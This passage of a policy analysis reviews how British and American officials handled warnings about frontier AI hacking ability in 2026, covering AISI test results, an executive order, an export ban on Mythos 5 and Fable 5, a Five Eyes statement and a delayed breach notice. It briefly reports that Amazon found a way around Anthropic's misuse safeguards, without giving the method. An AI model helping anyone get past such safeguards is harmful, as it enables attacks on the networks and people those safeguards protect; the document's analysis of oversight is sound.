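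The rise from three successes to six may be partly luck. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still lead by at least that much nearly one time in five. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of improvement. It also means that if officials test a model only once, before its release, their results can be out of date a month later even if no new model has appeared.

The test conditions make the results hard to apply to real targets. The networks were small and had no active defenders, and the model began with access to them, so the results are a better guide to attacks on a poorly protected firm than on a large bank. AISI thought its limits on text and its simple software setup made the models look weaker than they were.

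Some observers doubted that Mythos Preview was such a leap. Epoch AI's *Compiling all the public evidence on Mythos Preview’s cyber abilities* records their argument that GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of tests, and that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. The test results are good evidence that Anthropic's model was not unique, but they do not count against a jump, since two companies could have made one at about the same time, as AISI's figures suggest they did. The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence because attackers need time to master a new model.

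AISI had given strategic warning of a jump like this. *AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report* drew on two years of research on more than 30 systems, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. But AISI did not publish its February estimate until 13 May (date inferred from Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*), five weeks after Mythos Preview became public knowledge. By the time outsiders learned of the faster trend, two models had already exceeded it. Ministers may have known sooner, since AISI is part of the government.

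### From 90 days to 30

Trump was due to sign an executive order in response on 21 May but postponed it, saying he did not like "certain aspects" of it. He had reportedly heard objections from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Trump worried that the policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026).

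The May draft of the executive order would have let the government examine a model for up to 90 days before the developer gave it to other trusted partners, while some industry officials wanted 14 days. The version Trump signed on 2 June allowed 30, according to a comparison by the lobbying firm BGR (*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026)).

The order Trump signed, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 30 days to issue new instructions for protecting federal systems and to make security tools easier to get for bodies such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The Treasury was to set up a clearinghouse in which companies and agencies would find software flaws and coordinate repairs. Officials had 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking ability and a framework under which developers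 could volunteer their models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models".

The defensive measures made sense on almost any view of Mythos, since a hospital benefits from fixing its software whether or not attackers use AI. The testing provisions named one official to make the central judgement, which the AI Action Plan of 2025 had not done for intelligence on foreign AI. But cutting the maximum notice from 90 days to 30 gave up two months, half the shortest recent lag between closed and open-weight models in hacking ability. That could matter a good deal if officials need the time to prepare.

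Two senators thought the order was too weak. The day after Trump signed it, Warner told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a purely voluntary system would put the banks and national security at risk, FedScoop reports. On 4 June, Elizabeth Warren wrote to Bessent about the danger to the financial system as Anthropic prepared to release models like Mythos (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Presses Secretary Bessent on Cybersecurity Resilience of Financial Sector*, 2026).

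On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a limited group and Fable 5, a restricted version of it, to the public. The government's testing framework was not due until 1 August.

### What Mythos did to classified systems

Two days later Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, said in a hearing that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" in hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, the director of the NSA. The Economist repeated the remark, and many people online took it to mean that AI had become far more dangerous than anyone had thought.

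Mythos had been part of a controlled exercise. A US official told the Associated Press that intelligence agencies had worked with Anthropic, through Project Glasswing, to test the security of highly sensitive government systems. The model identified certain flaws within hours, but that did not mean it could exploit them in that time (Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026)). An attacker who finds a flaw still has to exploit it and get past any other defences. Defense One recounts that another official told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood Rudd.

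Neither account was neutral, since Warner wanted compulsory rules and the anonymous officials had reason to make classified systems sound safe. But Warner and the officials agreed that the model quickly found weaknesses in some of the best-protected networks in the country. This was an important warning, and it was unusually useful because the people who received it owned the networks and could repair them.

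The warning became less accurate as it reached the public. The witnesses at the banking committee's hearing, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), came from a technology trade association and three research institutes, so no NSA witness was there to correct the remark. People who read the quotation could easily have believed that a hostile AI had gained free access to government secrets.

### The export control of 12 June

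The next day, Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department placed Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls as cyber weapons, according to Breaking Defense (2026). This barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to them, including those in the United States and those it employed. Anthropic said it could not exclude only foreigners, and late that night it cut off access for everyone. The Straits Times' *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons* calls this the first time a government had forced a company to withdraw a frontier model.

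Amazon had reportedly told the government that it had found a way around Anthropic's safeguards against misuse. It took its urgent concerns to Bessent, who did not directly oversee AI testing (Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026)). Bessent was a plausible contact because Trump's order had just given the Treasury a part in designing the testing framework, but CAISI was supposed to be the industry's main contact for testing.

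The government did not publish the order or its reasons, so its case has to be inferred. Fable 5 was publicly available, and if Amazon was right, people abroad might have used it for attacks that its safeguards were meant to prevent. A ban would prevent that while officials investigated. On 30 June John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, said that it was "not misplaced" to compare the abilities of such models to "digital nuclear weapons", and accused America's adversaries of trying to steal its advances. Parameter (2026) relays a Semafor report that officials also had intelligence that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. If true, this would greatly strengthen the case for a quick ban, but the government has not confirmed it.

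Anthropic replied that the safeguard problem was minor and that other companies' models had it too. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives from companies including Adobe and Nvidia asked the administration to lift the ban. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that removing them would hurt defenders more than adversaries.

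The action threshold makes the experts' argument clearer. Suppose, with invented figures, that attacks using such models would do 1,000 units of damage and that the ban would do defenders 20 units of harm. If the ban would prevent a fifth of the damage, it is worth imposing whenever the probability of attacks is above 10 per cent. If attackers can switch to other models and the ban would prevent only a fiftieth, it would do no more good than harm even if attacks were certain. The dispute was therefore mainly about how much more dangerous Mythos was than its rivals. On the public evidence the experts were probably right, since GPT-5.5 had done nearly as well in AISI's narrow tests and Epoch AI found Mythos 5 only modestly better than Mythos Preview on hacking benchmarks. But they were judging from published results, and a serious theft by China would have changed the calculation.

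The ban immediately hurt defenders. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration among security companies that had been counting on the models. More surprisingly, parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5. An official said that the agency's "red teams", who test American networks by attacking them, could no longer use Mythos because they were authorized to use it through Project Glasswing. The agency may have kept some access to earlier versions. Ten days before the ban, Trump had made the NSA's director responsible for judging which models were dangerous. Officials either had not considered how the ban would affect the agency's own testing or had considered it and gone ahead anyway.

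On 26 June the government let a restricted circle of American partners use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 was still offline four days later.

### A warning to company boards

On 22 June, while the ban was in force, the heads of six cyber security agencies issued a joint warning. The agencies belong to the countries of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) said that frontier models were likely to exceed what industry expected and to transform both attack and defence, and that the timeline was months, not years.

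They did not say exactly what would happen within months. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* interpreted the warning to mean that advanced hacking models would become widely available, while Defense One took it to mean that such models could sharply change the threat. The statement names no model and gives no probabilities. By June at least two models had completed a long simulated attack, so the main developments still to come were the spread of this ability and its use against real networks. They might have been clearer if they had said that closed models already had the ability and given a range of dates for when anyone might be able to download a model that had it.

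The agencies addressed business leaders rather than ministers. They advised companies to connect fewer systems to the internet, install security updates faster, replace old software, limit who can log in to important systems and rehearse for a breach. They admitted that none of this was new, and CyberScoop also noted that many experts had been saying much the same for a year. But the advice now had the authority of five governments behind it, so a security manager who had failed to win a bigger budget could show the board a warning from the NSA. All the measures also help against ordinary attackers, so a company loses little by taking them even if the forecast proves wrong.

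The statement came 76 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which seems slow for advice this general. The agencies could have given the same advice in April, or even the previous November, when AISI first estimated the trend.

### Did the government create a licence without a law?

On the day the government partly lifted the ban, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 with very limited access. For the first time, OpenAI agreed to let officials vet each authorised partner. Critics called the government's orders a de facto licensing scheme.

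Under section 3(c) of Trump's order of 2 June, nothing in that section authorises compulsory licensing of new models, but the government keeps its powers under other laws. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) concludes that the June ban most likely rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Officials had used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, usually naming particular customers, but had never applied one to every foreigner in the world.

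The critics' description is largely accurate. Anthropic could not offer its models to foreigners without the government's permission, and OpenAI submitted its customers for approval. OpenAI did so voluntarily, but it had an obvious reason to cooperate, because its main rival had lost its newest products overnight to the ban two weeks earlier. No published evidence shows that the ban influenced OpenAI's decision, so the link is inferred from the timing.

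An open licensing law would have specified which abilities trigger a review, who decides, how long it takes and how developers can appeal. The June arrangement made none of this public. Just Security argues that without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may have had no option but to issue one-off private directives, which leave industry and the public ignorant of the threat. Trump's advisers had resisted a formal system because they feared it would slow innovation. The improvised system was faster to create and easier to reverse, but harder for companies to plan for, and the delay it imposed on Anthropic's customers began without notice.

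The secrecy also makes it impossible to rule out a worse explanation, that the ban was not really a response to a warning about hacking. In February the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company had objected to some military uses of its AI. Some observers suspected that the government had singled out the company for that reason. Officials could have answered the suspicion by publishing their reasons for the ban and applying the same test to other models.

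### The Medicare breach: 84 days from access to notice

The Australian government received notice of a breach of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, 84 days after it happened. The breach took place on 18 June, four days before the head of Australia's cyber security centre signed the joint statement. OpenAI discovered the breach in August, and the government was notified on 10 September.

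The delay consisted of the time before OpenAI discovered the breach and the time between discovery and notice. If OpenAI discovered the breach on 1 August, discovery took 44 days and notice another 40. If it did so on 31 August, the figures are 74 days and 10. Whatever the exact date, faster reporting alone could have removed less than half of the delay. Reducing the rest required better monitoring.

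Even the shorter reporting delay would have exceeded the 72-hour limit in New York's coming law on AI incidents. It would have met California's 15-day limit only if the discovery came on or after 26 August. Under both laws, developers report to the state's own officials, so a foreign government whose records are at risk would still depend on the company or an American official to inform it.

Discovery also rarely happens all at once. A company may see something odd, spend a week finding out whether it is real, and take longer to work out whose system is involved. Such checks may have taken up some of the time between August and 10 September. But a company can send an early notice marked as unconfirmed, and the system's owner can often check its own records faster than an outsider.

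### An intelligence chief in charge of policy

On 29 September Trump met AI executives at the White House and announced that several companies had signed a voluntary accord on internal and external reviews of their work (KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026)). The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to the business news outlet NDTV Profit. They included Meta, which had not agreed to government testing by May. An outside reviewer may notice a danger that a company's own staff have missed or played down. But because the accord is voluntary, a company can largely choose how to respond to a reviewer's findings.

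On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. The group coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers and religious organisations. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's head of research and the head of the federal personnel office. It reports to Trump and to Susie Wiles, his chief of staff. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* notes that it coordinates policy and is not a conventional regulator.

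Clayton said the group had 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the government should do. If that period began with the announcement, the report would be due about 1 February 2027. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that, under its charter, the group will also review how the government learns of breaches and other incidents, and recommend stronger responses under existing powers. This work would cover a problem close to the one the Medicare breach exposed.

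The appointment could reduce the steps between getting evidence and acting on it. Clayton oversees the agencies that collect intelligence on foreign AI, and he can now take their findings directly into policy discussions. In June, different people handled Amazon's report, the NSA's tests and the Commerce Department's ban. A coordinator might have seen that the ban would cut off the NSA's testers. With one person in charge, each office will also find it harder to assume that another is responsible. Clayton previously chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which makes companies disclose risks to investors, and his experience of getting unwelcome facts out of firms may also help.

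Clayton's dual role creates an obvious danger that policy will shape the intelligence. In September, before his appointment, he argued publicly against pausing AI development, because other countries would carry on. He has since said that "the risk of not being first is high". He may be right on both points. But his group must now assess the technology's risks, and analysts who find evidence for a pause, one of the main possible responses, will report to a man who has already publicly rejected it. The dispute over the Iraq estimates showed that analysts can come under this kind of pressure without anyone giving an order. The dual role also makes a fair postmortem harder, because the official who would normally examine whether intelligence had failed would be one of the policymakers under examination.

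Clayton also has limited means for what is now a larger job. When Trump chose him in June, an official told Axios that the president wanted to wind down the intelligence director's office as much as possible (Axios' *Trump picks Jay Clayton for Director of National Intelligence* (2026)). His predecessor, Bill Pulte, carried out four rounds of layoffs before Clayton took over on 3 August (ODNI's *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence* (2026)). Clayton arrived during a lapse in government surveillance powers (Washington Examiner's *Jay Clayton to take over as DNI on Monday*). The group's named leaders do not include the commerce secretary, whose department tests AI models and imposed the June ban.

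DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, writes that Clayton will lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, which takes the role well beyond foreign threats. Companies and civic groups may be wary of sharing sensitive information with the head of American intelligence, although some companies may trust him to keep their secrets better than a civilian regulator would.

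*The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that by 19 October Clayton had received mostly positive reviews in Washington for a task force that was concentrating on existing law. Fifteen days is too short to show whether he can keep assessment and policy apart. He could do this by having the agencies write their assessment of AI risks separately, with any dissents recorded, before his group recommends a policy. Lord Butler's recommendation for Britain after Iraq had the same aim.

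### Judging the year

| Interval in 2026 | Elapsed time |
|---|---|
| Announcement of Mythos Preview to AISI's publication of the faster trend | 36 days |
| Announcement of Mythos Preview to the signed executive order | 56 days |
| Announcement of Mythos Preview to the Five Eyes statement | 76 days |
| Announcement of Mythos Preview to the voluntary accord | 175 days |
| Postponement of the first executive order to the export control | 22 days |
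| Release of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to the export control | 3 days |
| Export control to its partial lifting | 14 days |
| Medicare access to government notice | 84 days |

On Ikani's analytical dimension, the year was a near success. AISI had identified the trend before the jump and had noticed by February that it was speeding up. It underestimated the next two models, but it tested them, published its methods and said plainly what it could not measure. The NSA's exercise on classified systems also found weaknesses. This judgment applies mainly to Britain, because much less is known about what American agencies had forecast before April.

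The process deserves a lower grade, somewhere between a moderate result and a significant failure. The February estimate stayed internal for about three months, a senator gave the public a distorted account of a secret test, and the predictions in the five governments' joint statement were vague. Officials learned of the safeguard problem quickly, but their response disrupted the work of the NSA's own testers. The Medicare notice took 12 weeks. Still, most of the warnings reached someone who could use them. In the DeepSeek case a year earlier, there was little public sign that officials had received any.

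The response rates as moderate on the political dimension. Leaders took the danger seriously, and 56 days is fast for an executive order. But they were inconsistent about how much intervention the danger justified. On 21 May Trump would not sign an order for voluntary reviews of up to 90 days, and 22 days later his administration forced two models off the market. New information from Amazon may explain part of the change. It would have helped to agree in advance how serious a safeguard failure had to be to trigger action, and whether officials would then warn the company, limit some customers' access or withdraw the model.

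The pace of the later decisions is more worrying. If open-weight developers had matched Mythos Preview as quickly as they matched earlier models, they would have caught up between early August and early November. The testing framework came at the start of that period and the accord in the middle, and Clayton's report will come about three months after its end. AISI warned that past gaps might not predict this one, so the government may have had more time than this estimate suggests, or less.

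Leaders had several useful options and took some of them, so this was not a clear response failure. The defensive measures in the June order were probably the most valuable, because they would help no matter which model an attacker used. The political response would deserve a higher rating if evidence showed that hospitals, banks and utilities repaired their systems faster after June.
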